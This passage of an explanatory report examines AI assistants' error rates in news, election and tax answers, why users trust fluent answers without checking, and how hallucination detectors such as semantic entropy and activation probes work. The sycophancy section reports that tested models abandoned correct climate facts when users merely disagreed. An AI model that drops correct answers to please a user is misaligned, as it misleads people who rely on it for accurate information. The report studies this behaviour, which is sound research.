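Much of the variation in error rates comes from what the auditors counted as a failure. In the EBU–BBC study, 45% of news answers had a significant issue. The News' *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds* adds that 81% had some kind of problem, and beSpacific's *Largest Study of Its Kind Shows AI Assistants Misrepresent News Content* reports that 20% had major accuracy issues, such as invented details or outdated information. Similarly, 90% of the election answers in Forum AI's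 audit failed on accuracy, bias or sources, but nearly 36% contained a factual error.

Poor sourcing accounts for much of the difference between the 45% of answers with significant issues of any kind and the 20% with significant accuracy issues. A bad link in a correct answer is a fault in a news service, but it doesn't give the reader a false belief. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing. If each assistant gave a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 35%.

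De la Fuente and colleagues separate false answers from incomplete ones more clearly. Of the ordinary English answers, 6% were inaccurate and another 6% were outdated. Meta's Muse Spark, for instance, twice gave the election date as 4 November 2026, a day late. A further 16% were accurate but left out something a voter might need, such as a deadline or the option to cast a provisional ballot without the required identification. The researchers count these as failures because someone who follows such an answer could still lose their vote. That standard seems right for voting, although it would be harsh for a quiz question.

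Saturn required even more, passing an answer only if it contained every required figure, rule, warning and deadline. Under this standard, a model can get most details right and still fail most questions. For example, if each answer needs eight such items and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, it will get all eight right only 43% of the time (0.9 to the eighth power). The example is invented, but the result matches the average pass rate that Saturn found.

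Saturn's list of faults is consistent with this. More than half of the failures were omissions, with 37.1% incomplete in some general way and 18.4% lacking a required figure, limit or deadline. Invented rules made up 6.1% and outdated regulations 2.3%. If each failed answer falls under one heading, about 32% of all answers failed through omission and about 3.5% because the model made up a rule. The remaining third or so of failures had other causes, so the share of answers with a false statement could be much higher than 3.5%.

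### The choice of questions

The measured error rate depends on the choice of questions nearly as much as on how the answers are marked. De la Fuente and colleagues chose states partly because their election rules had recently changed or were the subject of lawsuits, which made outdated answers more likely. A court ruled in 2025 that Pennsylvania could not reject a postal ballot merely because the voter had left the date off the envelope or got it wrong. All six models answered, in at least one of the two languages, that the state could reject such a ballot. The share of outdated or inaccurate answers was 7% for Georgia and 28% for Ohio, so the average for all ten states is a poor guide for a voter in either.

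In Saturn's results, the models passed 54% of the time on general questions that needed no calculation, but 12% of the time on harder questions with several parts, where tax rules interacted.

Multiple-choice questions make chatbots look more accurate, since even a guess is sometimes right. When Suzgun and Zou had chatbots answer in their own words, accuracy dropped by 16 to 17 percentage points. A drop of that size would take a chatbot from 95% accuracy to about 78%, so more than one answer in five would be wrong. That error rate is close to the 20% of answers that had major accuracy issues in the EBU and BBC study, but the two studies used different questions and models, so the match may be a coincidence.

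Models gave more wrong answers when the question contained a small mistake. Suzgun and Zou altered one detail in some of their questions, such as who had said something. Four leading models had scored between 88% and 96% on the original questions. On the altered ones, Grok 4 scored 70% and GPT-5 only 19%. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false details but gave the right answer only 55% of the time.

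The election study seems to contradict this, because its six models rejected 91% of the false or misleading claims in the English questions and endorsed only 1%. But those claims concerned well-known controversies that journalists had already published fact checks on, while Suzgun and Zou altered small details of that day's news. However, when Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online, several repeated misinformation even after the charity had published its fact checks.

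Models can also leave out a fact that they give when someone asks for it directly. Utah asks postal voters to write four digits from an identity document on their ballots, but officials will still count a ballot without them if the signature matches. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked about this rule, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. Of 36 answers to broader questions about postal voting, nine mentioned the four digits, and only four of those explained the alternative. A voter who didn't already know about the rule would probably never learn of the alternative.

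### Differences between users, versions and dates

Error rates also vary by language, which an overall average doesn't show. In the election study, 71% of ordinary English answers were accurate and complete, compared with 55% of Spanish ones. Omissions caused most of the gap, but outdated or inaccurate answers also rose, from 12% to 18%. Suzgun and Zou found that average accuracy was 79.3% in Hindi and between 88.9% and 91.3% in the other five services. The chatbots could read Hindi well enough, but their searches often missed the Hindi article and returned an English page on the same broad subject. For example, the answer to a question about Indian merchant sailors' share of the world's workforce was 10%, taken from an English-language website, but the BBC's Hindi report had said 7%.

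Full Fact found a similar problem within one language. Several models gave a single answer to questions where the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Such an answer may be right for most British readers but wrong for someone in Belfast.

Error rates also differ between models. In Saturn's test, free models failed 63% of the time and paid ones 49%. In the election study, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers to 89% of the ordinary English questions, and Muse Spark to 61%. Answers without citations, which the models probably gave without searching, were complete only a third of the time. The researchers asked each question once and reached five of the six models through developer interfaces, so voters using the ordinary apps may get somewhat different answers.

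These figures also go out of date quickly. EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue its research on a rolling basis, but in July 2026 it was still quoting the 45% from the previous summer (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026). Since that summer, companies have replaced the models behind all four assistants, and the top net score on AA-Omniscience has risen from 4.8 to 67 on a harder set of questions. The 45% therefore probably overstates how often today's assistants mislead people about the news. It is hard to tell by how much, because AA-Omniscience tests memory, whereas most of the errors that Suzgun and Zou classified began with a search that missed the right article.

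## Why people believe answers without checking them

A system's error rate counts all its false answers, including those that readers catch, which do little harm. How many false answers people believe depends on how convincing the answers are and, separately, on whether checking them seems worth the trouble. Someone who asks for an actor's name may suspect the answer is wrong but not check it, because a mistake wouldn't matter. A patient who asks for a drug dose may find the answer so convincing that they never think to check it. A quicker way to check might persuade the first person to do so, but it wouldn't help the patient.

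### What makes an answer convincing

Fluent writing persuades people partly because it used to be evidence that the writer knew the subject. A person who knows nothing about a museum's history will struggle to write three smooth paragraphs about it, but a language model can do so easily. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) summarises earlier experiments in which people trusted fluent, well-structured answers more, whether or not they were true. A confident tone also led people to overestimate a model's reliability. References raised trust even when they were invented or irrelevant, although trust usually fell once people looked them up.

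*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) reports that several people in another experiment called a chatbot more reliable than a web search because its answers "made sense". This is a poor test of reliability, because nearly all hallucinations make sense too.

Specific detail also makes people more likely to believe an answer. "The museum opened on 11 May 1987" sounds better informed than "the museum opened in the late 1980s", but it is less likely to be true, since an exact date can be wrong in more ways. A person who gives an exact date usually looked it up or was there, but DeepSeek-V3 gave three exact birthdays for Adam Kalai without any basis for them.

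People who judge answers by how well the answers are written will mostly catch the badly written errors. Ryser and colleagues surveyed 192 people, nearly all in Germany and Switzerland, in December 2024 and January 2025. Of the 187 who used language models, 68% said they had come across a hallucination, and more than half of those had recognised it by the poor quality of the content. 14% weren't sure whether they had ever met one. One of them had noticed none but could not rule out having missed some, which is probably true of anyone who hasn't noticed any.

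The company's reputation probably matters too. The false answer about Hulk Hogan appeared under the name of a company that people associate with finding information, on a page they have used for decades to do so. It is hard to say how much this adds to their trust without an experiment that shows people the same answer under different companies' names.

A good record is a better reason for trust, but it can mislead when the questions change. In November 2026 UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, and University College London published *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, a test of up to 33 models. The best models got 88% to 96% of textbook-style climate questions right, as Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026) reports. The strongest scored 71% to 77% when judging whether a piece of evidence supported a claim. The researchers also asked whether two climate policies together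 would achieve more than, less than or the same as their separate effects. The models averaged 33.8%, no better than guessing.

People trying out a chatbot usually ask about something they already know, which is likely to be a textbook fact. They find it right nine times in ten and then ask it to compare two policies. They cannot tell from the wording of the answer that, on this kind of question, the model does about as well as guessing at random among three answers.

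### What models know and what people think they know

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) measured how far readers' confidence in an answer differs from the model's own. They showed people questions with a language model's answers and explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They then compared these estimates with the probability the model had assigned to each answer, which ordinary users never see.

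They looked for two gaps between readers and the model. The calibration gap is the difference between the readers' confidence and the model's. For example, if a model assigns its ten answers an average 60% probability of being right, and six are right, readers who put the chance at 80% overestimate it by 20 points. The discrimination gap is the difference between how well the readers' confidence separates right answers from wrong ones and how well the model's does.

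Readers did worse than the models on both measures. When given the models' ordinary explanations, readers overestimated how often the answers were right. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. Someone who doubts an answer and asks a chatbot to explain further will therefore probably find the longer reply more convincing, even if it contains no new evidence.

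When the researchers changed the explanations to match the model's confidence, using phrases such as "I am not sure" where the probability was low, both gaps narrowed. Some of the information readers need is therefore already in the model, but the usual confident wording hides it. The models were of the GPT-4o generation or older, so the size of the gaps may have changed since.

Explanations can help people as well as persuade them, but an explanation that is equally persuasive whether it is right or wrong helps only when it is right. Yazan and colleagues describe an experiment by Si and colleagues in which people checked claims using either ChatGPT or passages from Wikipedia. The ChatGPT group was faster and about as accurate overall, but its accuracy fell when ChatGPT's explanation was wrong.

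### When a check is worth the trouble

Even a doubtful reader may decide not to check, and that can be a sensible decision. A check is worthwhile when the chance of error, p, times the loss from acting on it, L, is greater than the cost of checking, c. But a check can miss an error, so the full condition is

p × L × d > c

where d is the chance that the check finds the error.

Oumi put the error rate of Google's AI Overviews at 15% and, four months later, at 9%. Suppose that a wrong answer costs the reader 30 minutes, perhaps for a trip to a shop that turns out to be closed. A check takes three minutes and finds three errors in four. (All these figures except the error rates are invented.)

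| | 15% wrong | 9% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Average time saved by a check | 0.15 × 30 × 0.75 = 3.4 minutes | 0.09 × 30 × 0.75 = 2.0 minutes |
| Worth three minutes? | Yes | No |
| False answers believed, per 100 answers | 3.75 | 9 |
| Time lost to checks and errors, per 100 answers | 412.5 minutes | 270 minutes |

A lower error rate doesn't guarantee fewer false beliefs. The reader checks every answer from the worse system and believes fewer than four false ones in a hundred, but checks none from the better system and believes nine. The reader is still better off with the better system, having saved more than two hours.

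A choice that is sensible for the reader may be worse for other people. If the reader repeats a wrong answer to colleagues or puts it in a report, those people can lose far more than 30 minutes, but the reader may count only their own loss. The example also treats every question as equally important, whereas a reader should keep checking the important ones. With these figures, a check is worthwhile at the 15% error rate if a mistake would waste more than about 27 minutes, and at the 9% rate if it would waste more than about 44.

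The other two terms help explain why people so rarely use links. A link that leads to a long page, or to a page that doesn't settle the matter, lowers d and raises c. If a check found only one error in four, it would save 1.1 minutes on average even at the 15% error rate. Paid raters in the 2023 audit of search engines needed about four minutes to judge an answer with its citations, and few people will spend that long to find out when a museum opened.

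Readers also have to guess p, the chance that the answer in front of them is wrong, and convincing writing can lower their guess. If an assured, detailed answer makes a reader put p at 5% instead of 15%, the apparent value of checking drops from 3.4 minutes to 1.1. The reader may do the calculation correctly and still get the wrong result, because the way the answer was written influenced their estimate of p.

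Experience tends to further discourage checking. If 9% of answers are wrong, a check that catches three-quarters of errors will find nothing about 93% of the time. Readers notice the effort they spend on those checks, but someone who skips a check and believes a false answer may never find out. The effort of checking is therefore much more visible than the benefit.

Some people do take the stakes into account. One respondent to Ryser and colleagues' survey wrote, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%", but put their trust at 70% to 80% when the answer had to be correct. Taken literally, this is a mistake, since an answer doesn't become less likely to be true because more depends on it. Higher stakes raise L but leave p unchanged. The confusion does no harm, though, because it leads to the right behaviour. About 11% of the users said they consciously adjusted their trust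 to the situation, and others may do so without having thought to mention it in an open-ended survey.

### How often people check

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. When a Google results page had an AI summary, they clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% when there was no summary. They clicked on a link inside the summary in 1% of visits. They stopped browsing after 26% of visits to pages with a summary and 16% of visits to pages without one.

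The difference between 8% and 15% may come partly from the kinds of searches rather than the summaries, since this was not an experiment. Google shows summaries more often for questions than for searches such as the name of a shop, where the person always meant to click through. The 1% figure doesn't have this problem and is more informative. It is still a rough measure of checking, because some people click to read more and others can check without clicking, as Punwasi could by looking one line down.

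Yazan and colleagues found something similar with a chatbot that always supplied links. Their browser extension recorded the pages that participants opened while answering questions. Excluding other AI tools, only 1% of those pages were ones the chatbot had linked to. Participants who wanted to check an answer usually ran their own search instead. That may be wise, since cited pages often fail to support the answer, but it means the links did little beyond making the answers look trustworthy.

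Surveys suggest that most people don't regularly check what AI tells them. Ryser and colleagues cite a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy, and more than half reported mistakes at work from relying on it too much. They also cite the consultancy EY, which found that fewer than a third of users regularly verify what AI produces (27% in Germany). People know they ought to check and may overstate how often they do, so the true rate of checking may be lower. The surveys also cover all kinds of output, from emails to code, and don't show whether people who rarely check are careless or check only the answers that matter most.

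### Habit and friendliness

Yazan and colleagues tested what makes people check answers when checking is easy. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer already shown and a button that opened a Google search. The chatbot was right on three and wrong on the other three, in a random arrangement. One question was which single man-eating animal had killed the most people. The right answer was the Champawat tigress, and the wrong one was the Anopheles mosquito, which is not a single animal.

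The chatbots differed partly in tone. Some participants used a neutral chatbot, and others used a warm one that gave the same answers rewritten with emojis and emotional words. The warm answers opened with "Amazing question!" and closed with an offer to explore the subject further.

Many participants seem to have decided whether to check before they saw an answer. Some always checked and others never did, whatever the question. Their existing attitudes, such as how much they trusted chatbots, explained this better than anything about the particular answer. If the chance of error and the stakes vary between questions, a fixed habit leads people to waste time checking safe answers or leave risky ones unchecked.

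When the chatbot was wrong, people also agreed with the warm version more often than with the neutral one. The researchers call this effect indirect and suspect that warmth makes people less certain of their own view. Since the two versions gave the same facts, the friendliness alone seems to have made the difference. The contrast was also fairly mild, because participants gave even the neutral chatbot an above-average score for warmth. Yazan and colleagues cite a related study by Takayanagi and colleagues, which found that people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more even though its guidance was worse.

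The experiment probably gives a distorted picture of how much people check, for two opposite reasons. First, the reward for accuracy was only 10p a question. Even someone who knew that the chatbot was wrong half the time could expect to gain at most 5p from a check, which is about 14 seconds' pay at the study's rate of £12.50 an hour. By that standard, never checking was sensible, and the people who always checked must have cared about something other than the money. Second, to exclude people who weren't trying, the researchers removed anyone who had chosen the chatbot's answer every time and finished in under five minutes. But accepting every answer at once is also the clearest case of overreliance, and people who do this still use chatbots outside the study.

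### Planted errors

Whether someone accepts a false answer is easy to record, but that record doesn't show how they came to accept it. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied this process by giving 77 people, mostly students, a chatbot based on GPT-4 with errors planted in its answers, and logging their clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pasting.

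Participants had 15 minutes for each of three tasks. One was to rank 15 items by their usefulness for surviving on the moon or in a desert. The chatbot gave a false ranking and defended it, for instance by claiming that matches were crucial on the moon because oxygen was limited. Participants did one scenario with the chatbot and the other without it, so the researchers could measure how much it worsened their rankings. Another task was to summarise a 700-word science article, and the chatbot's version contained 11 small changes to the facts. The last was to plan a trip to Copenhagen, with 20 planted errors such as wrong admission prices. The researchers counted how many of the errors remained in people's summaries and itineraries.

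People who kept more of the errors in the chatbot's text tended to copy and paste long passages without editing them, five or six times a minute in the trip task. Those who kept fewer pasted one to three times a minute and often changed the text afterwards. They were also more likely to start by reading the task. One of them said they had begun with an idea of what they wanted to say and adapted the chatbot's text to it.

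In the survival task, careful participants also tended to read the chatbot's answer once and then do the ranking themselves, while others went back to it for each item. One careful participant asked what conditions were like on the moon and how each item might be used, and then worked out the order. Others asked for the finished ranking and copied it. People who ask for facts can reason from them and may notice if they don't fit together, but those who get only a ranking have to accept it or start again.

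One group of only nine people paused for a long time, typed and deleted questions to the chatbot, and then accepted its false ranking anyway. They evidently had doubts, but they either had no other source to consult or didn't want to consult one, so they asked the same chatbot, which had instructions to defend its errors.

Liu and colleagues interpret the careless pattern as fast, intuitive thinking and the careful one as slow, deliberate thinking. That may be right, but mouse movements are weak evidence of how someone is thinking. Part of the result is also almost inevitable, because anyone who pastes whole paragraphs also pastes the errors in them. The researchers also encouraged reliance by telling participants to use the chatbot and setting the time limits so that they would need it. The study is therefore better evidence of what uncritical acceptance looks like than of how common it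 is.

### Decisions made with a chatbot and with ordinary search

People who use a chatbot check less than people who use a search engine, but they don't always make worse decisions. Spatharioti and colleagues (2025) asked people to do a series of product research tasks with either a search tool based on a language model or a traditional search engine. The people with the language model needed fewer queries and were more satisfied. They made decisions about as accurately as the other group when the model's information was right, but many of them followed it when it was wrong. Yazan and colleagues write in their summary that the chatbot group tended to accept the first answer they received, even on difficult tasks where accuracy was low.

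Other comparisons they cite fit this pattern. Kaiser and colleagues asked people to choose the best of several options with ChatGPT or Google. The ChatGPT users visited fewer websites and did no worse. Liang and colleagues had people use both Bing Chat and Bing Search across 24 tasks. People performed about equally well with both, but felt more successful with Bing Chat. Skipping the checks did little damage in these studies, presumably because the chatbots were mostly right.

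Kim and colleagues let people consult any source they liked while answering medical questions. Those who also had an AI's answer checked other sources less and got fewer questions right than those who had no AI. Searching the web reduced blind agreement and improved accuracy, but not by enough to make up the difference. Already having an answer on the screen seems to change how people use other sources, so easy access to a search engine does not fully solve the problem.

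Averages over many questions can hide this. Suppose a chatbot is right on 90 questions and wrong on ten, its users follow it every time, and people with a search engine get 90 of the same hundred right through their own efforts. The two groups score the same. But the chatbot's users all make the same ten mistakes, whereas the searchers' mistakes are more likely to differ, so that when they compare notes, some of them will have the right answer. (The example is invented, but it is roughly what equal accuracy plus overreliance implies.)

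### Trusting correct answers too little

Overreliance is easier to study than underreliance because researchers can plant a false answer and see who believes it. But people also reject correct answers. Yazan and colleagues cite work by Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues in which some users hesitated to accept a model's predictions even though the model was much more accurate than people were. Explanations did not solve this problem.

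In their experiment, Yazan and colleagues describe the participants who checked every answer as underreliant, since some of them wrongly assumed that the questions were too hard for the chatbot. This stretches the term a little, because someone who checks a right answer and then accepts it loses some time but still holds a true belief. They lose more if the check goes wrong.

A check can quite easily go wrong. Across five experiments on false news, Aslett and colleagues found that searching online to evaluate an article made people 18% to 22% more likely to rate a false or misleading one as true. The simple rule for when to check leaves out this risk. Suppose, as before, that a check finds three errors in four, but that it also leads the reader to reject one right answer in 20. At a 9% error rate, checking a hundred answers corrects about seven wrong ones but leads the reader to reject about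 five right ones. The net gain of about two answers is hardly worth the effort, and it shrinks as systems improve, because there are fewer errors to find and more right answers to reject by mistake.

Participants in the warmth experiment who did a traditional web search were no more accurate than those who didn't, possibly because the researchers had picked questions on which sources conflict and had taken the wrong options from common misleading search results. A quick search on such questions is as likely to confuse as to help. The finding doesn't mean that web searches are useless for checking simple facts, such as a museum's opening hours.

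Learning about hallucinations can also make people trust answers too little. Ryser and colleagues showed respondents an example of a hallucination. About half of the users said that experiencing hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20% reported a minor loss and 31% a significant one. Some of these people had not known that hallucinations existed, and one wrote that every answer AI had ever given them now made them feel insecure. Another wondered about giving up ChatGPT entirely. A large loss of trust is reasonable for someone who had assumed that the answers were always right, but one example doesn't show how often such errors happen, and a person who stops using a system that is right nine times in ten has overcorrected.

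### Why asking the chatbot again is a poor check

The easiest way to check a chatbot's answer is to type "Are you sure?", which takes a few seconds. The reply looks like a second opinion, but chatbots tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. The reply therefore depends on what the user seems to believe as well as on the facts.

The UNESCO and University College London researchers tested this on 15 models by challenging their correct answers to climate questions. They first disagreed, then claimed to be experts, and finally presented fabricated evidence. Global Issues reports that every model gave way. Under enough pressure, some agreed that something other than carbon dioxide was mainly responsible for climate change. *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* (Das, 2026) reports that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points overall.

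Climate scientists judged these models' longer explanations comparable to PhD-level work, according to *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information* (Heath, 2026). A model can evidently explain the science at an expert level and then withdraw the explanation because a user disagreed.

About eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first disagreement, before anyone had claimed expertise or offered evidence. If the models started with about 90% of answers right, a fall of 31 to 35 points in accuracy means they gave up somewhat more than a third of their right answers. Eight-tenths of that is about 30%, so a plain "I don't think that's right" overturned roughly three right answers in ten.

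That is still enough to make the test misleading. Suppose a chatbot gives 91 right answers and nine wrong ones, and the user objects to all of them. If it changes 30% of the right answers, that makes about 27. Suppose it changes wrong answers twice as often, at 60%, which makes about five. (The 60% is an assumption, not a measurement.) More than four in five of the changed answers would have been right. Even if the chatbot changed every wrong answer, three-quarters of the changed answers would have been right. A user who takes a change of answer as an admission of error will usually be rejecting a right answer.

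An answer that a chatbot repeats when challenged is slightly more likely to be right than it was before the challenge. In this example, about 5% of the repeated answers are wrong, compared with 9% at the start. But the chatbot used by the nine hesitant participants in the planted-error study never changed its answer when challenged, so the repetition was no evidence that the answer was correct. A user at home can't tell whether a chatbot repeats an answer because the evidence for it is good or because it has made the same error twice.

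Asking the question again without disagreeing avoids the sycophancy, especially in a new conversation, where the earlier answer is no longer part of the model's input. If the two answers differ, at least one is wrong. Kalai and colleagues made models answer twice and found that such differences were a useful warning. If the answers agree, the user learns less, because some errors come up nearly every time.

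Checking an answer with a different chatbot may work better. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, participants who consulted another AI source were more accurate, although people who seek a second AI opinion may differ from the rest in other ways. A second chatbot helps more if it makes different mistakes from the first. But chatbots are often trained on much the same text and search the same web, and two that found the same planted page would give the same answer.

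## Detecting wrong answers automatically

Asking a chatbot "Are you sure?" is a poor check, but the company that runs it can have the model answer the same question ten times, examine the model's token probabilities, or compare the answer with documents. A hallucination detector is a program that uses such evidence to estimate whether an answer is wrong. Detectors don't change the model's answers, whereas training the model to abstain does. They are also different from tools that estimate whether a person or a machine wrote a text.

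In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran 16 detectors on 17 datasets and grouped them by how much access to the model they need. Some need only the text of the model's answers, some also need the token probabilities, and others need the model's internal calculations. More access raised the best scores but didn't reliably improve results, and a detector that worked well on one task or model could do badly on another. Gathering the evidence, for example by generating extra answers, often took the most computation.

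### How researchers score a detector

A detector gives each answer a risk score and flags those that score above a threshold chosen by the developer. A lower threshold catches more wrong answers but also flags more right ones.

The usual measure of a detector is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of wrong answers caught against the share of right answers flagged, at every threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. A perfect detector gets 1, and one that assigns risk scores at random gets 0.5.

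For example, suppose two wrong answers have risk scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three right answers have 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The wrong answer has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of one wrong and one right answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

AUROC is convenient for comparing detectors because it doesn't depend on the threshold or on how common errors are, but a company needs to know both to use a detector.

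### Asking the model several times

A language model draws its tokens at random, so a fact it has barely learned tends to come out differently each time. SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul and colleagues published in 2023, uses this variation to check an answer without an outside source. It generates more answers to the same question and tests whether they support or contradict the first one, as Li and colleagues explain. In the birthday test by Kalai and colleagues, for example, DeepSeek-V3's second and third dates both contradict its first.

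Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measured the disagreement among a model's answers as a single number. They used it to detect what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For instance, a model repeatedly asked the same question, which protein the drug sotorasib targets, sometimes answered KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D.

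Their method first draws ten answers to the question. It then sorts them into groups with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. Two answers go in the same group if each implies the other, given the question, and a second language model (GPT-3.5 in their tests) makes that judgement. Finally, the method calculates the entropy, a measure of how widely the answers are spread across the groups:

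semantic entropy = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

The sum runs over the groups, and P(c) is the probability of group c, which the method estimates from the token probabilities of the answers in it. If the token probabilities aren't available, P(c) can be the group's share of the ten answers, which worked about as well.

Suppose a model answers ten times when Bob Marley's home became a museum. Five answers mean 1986, three mean 1987 and two mean 1985. The entropy is then

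−(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03

The entropy is measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. It is zero if all ten answers agree, because they form one group with a probability of 1, and ln 10, or about 2.30, if all ten differ.

The score describes the whole set of answers, so it is 1.03 whether the product displays 1986 or 1987, and an alarm doesn't show which year is right. Answers can also disagree without any of them being wrong. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) mentions a question about how many people sit on a criminal jury. The accepted answers include 6, 7, 12 and 15, because the number depends on the country or state.

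In a 2024 comparison by Farquhar and colleagues, semantic entropy clearly outperformed the other methods. Its AUROC averaged 0.79 across 30 combinations of tasks and models, against 0.69 for entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning. The models tested, which included LLaMA 2, are now several generations old.

This check takes a lot of computation because it requires generating ten extra answers and comparing them. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) reduced the number of answers needed for the same performance by 41% on average, but the check still needs several for every question.

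Long answers take more work to check because they contain many claims. Farquhar and colleagues tested 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 minor public figures. A model turned each claim into questions that the claim might answer, GPT-4 answered each question three more times, and the researchers averaged the entropy across the questions. They didn't compare regenerated biographies because one version might cover the person's family and another their career.

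### Errors that come up every time

If the model answers 1987 all ten times, the semantic entropy is zero whether 1987 is right or wrong. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong, for instance because it learned a common misconception from its training text.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much worse detectors perform on errors that a model repeats consistently. They called an error self-consistent if 15 further samples all had the same meaning as the original wrong answer. Across four models, the AUROC of semantic entropy was between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied, but between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent ones. It can fall below 0.5 because self-consistent wrong answers never vary, while some right answers do, so the detector tends to rate the right answers as riskier.

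This problem probably won't go away as models improve. In the Llama and Qwen families, larger models made far fewer errors that vary when the same question is asked repeatedly, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common. A method based on disagreement therefore finds a shrinking share of the remaining errors.

Results on newer models are consistent with this. Pawar and colleagues, who work at the bank BNY, tested 13 detectors on GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from 2026. Standard semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.62 on their seven datasets, so it was no better than chance on some of them. Depending on the dataset, all the sampled answers fell into one group for 39% to 99% of the questions the model got wrong.

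But the way they grouped the answers may explain part of this failure. They compared numerical representations of the texts and merged those above a similarity threshold, instead of testing whether each answer implied the other. Two sums of money that differ by one digit could therefore end up in the same group. On a task of reading handwritten cheques, semantic entropy scored exactly 0.50, whereas a measure that used the degree of similarity between the same answers scored 0.77. The grouping had evidently discarded useful differences between the answers. Farquhar and colleagues had the opposite problem when their method treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers about the launch of a television service. How different two answers must be to belong in separate groups depends on the question, so a fixed rule will sometimes group them wrongly.

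Web search could make consistent errors more common, because a model that receives Germain's hot-dog article before each of its ten attempts will probably name the same champion every time.

Long answers have another weakness, because each claim becomes part of the input for the next. Once a biography has given someone the wrong university, the model may confidently add a matching city and degree. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) used four small Qwen3 models to compare the first false claim in a run with the false claims directly after it. The later claims had about 30% lower semantic entropy and were nearly four times as numerous (10,900 against 2,858). The number of later false claims for each first one fell from six in the smallest model to about two in the largest, so it may be lower still in the much bigger models behind popular chatbots.

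A second model can help detect wrong answers that the first model gives consistently, which repeated sampling can't catch. Among questions to which Qwen2.5-14B consistently gave the same wrong answer, Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%. Tan and colleagues therefore had a second model process the first model's answer and trained a detector on the internal calculations of both.

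### Token probabilities and internal activations

The evidence that takes the least computation to get is the probability the model gave to each token it chose. A low probability for the "7" in "1987" suggests that another digit was nearly as likely. The model calculates these probabilities anyway, so reading them takes almost no extra computation, although some companies don't reveal them to outside developers.

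Published results disagree on how well this works. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, combined the average and the highest uncertainty over an answer's tokens. On eight sets of questions and ten models, their score did about as well as methods that need several answers to each question. Yet *PARALLAX* (2026) reports that token probabilities barely separate false responses from well-supported ones, with an AUROC of 0.54 on TruthfulQA and 0.51 on another benchmark. The choice of questions probably explains some of the difference, because TruthfulQA's questions invite common misconceptions, and a model may well give a high probability to a falsehood that many people have written down.

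A detector can also use the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that it calculates at each layer on the way to the next token. Even a small model such as Gemma-2-2b produces 2,304 of them per layer for each token. A probe is a small program that learns to estimate from these numbers whether the answer is wrong. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

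p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b a constant. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. To set the weights, developers need thousands of answers that someone has marked as right or wrong. After that, running the probe takes very little extra computation per answer.

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi et al., 2025) trains probes to find invented names, dates and references while a model is still writing. The researchers had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web and mark which of these items were invented in a large collection of long answers, then trained on about 25,000 marked answers, including some short ones. The probe scores every token, and each item gets the highest score among its tokens. Their best version also makes small adjustments to the model, which improve detection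 but can slightly change what it writes.

The table shows the results for Llama-3.3-70B. The last column gives the share of errors that the best probe caught at a threshold where it also flagged 10% of correct items.

| Type of answer | AUROC, semantic entropy | AUROC, best probe | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers, general | 0.71 | 0.90 | 72% |
| Long answers, medical | 0.60 | 0.91 | 71% |
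| Short trivia answers | 0.81 | 0.98 | 95% |
| Mathematics | 0.79 | 0.88 | 65% |

These are among the best published results for long answers, and the probe was not trained on any medical or mathematics test questions. Obeso and colleagues still consider it too unreliable for practical use. It also mainly detects invented items and can miss false connections between real ones, such as when an answer credits one composer's symphony to another.

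Outsiders can't read the activations of a closed commercial model, but they could pass its text through an open model and probe that one. Obeso and colleagues tried this with five open models. A probe's AUROC usually fell by only 0.02 to 0.04 on another model's answers. The probes did worse on text from larger models, perhaps because the smaller model hasn't learned some of the facts that the larger one has. This would matter if someone used a small open model to check a leading commercial one.

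### Detectors on unfamiliar subjects

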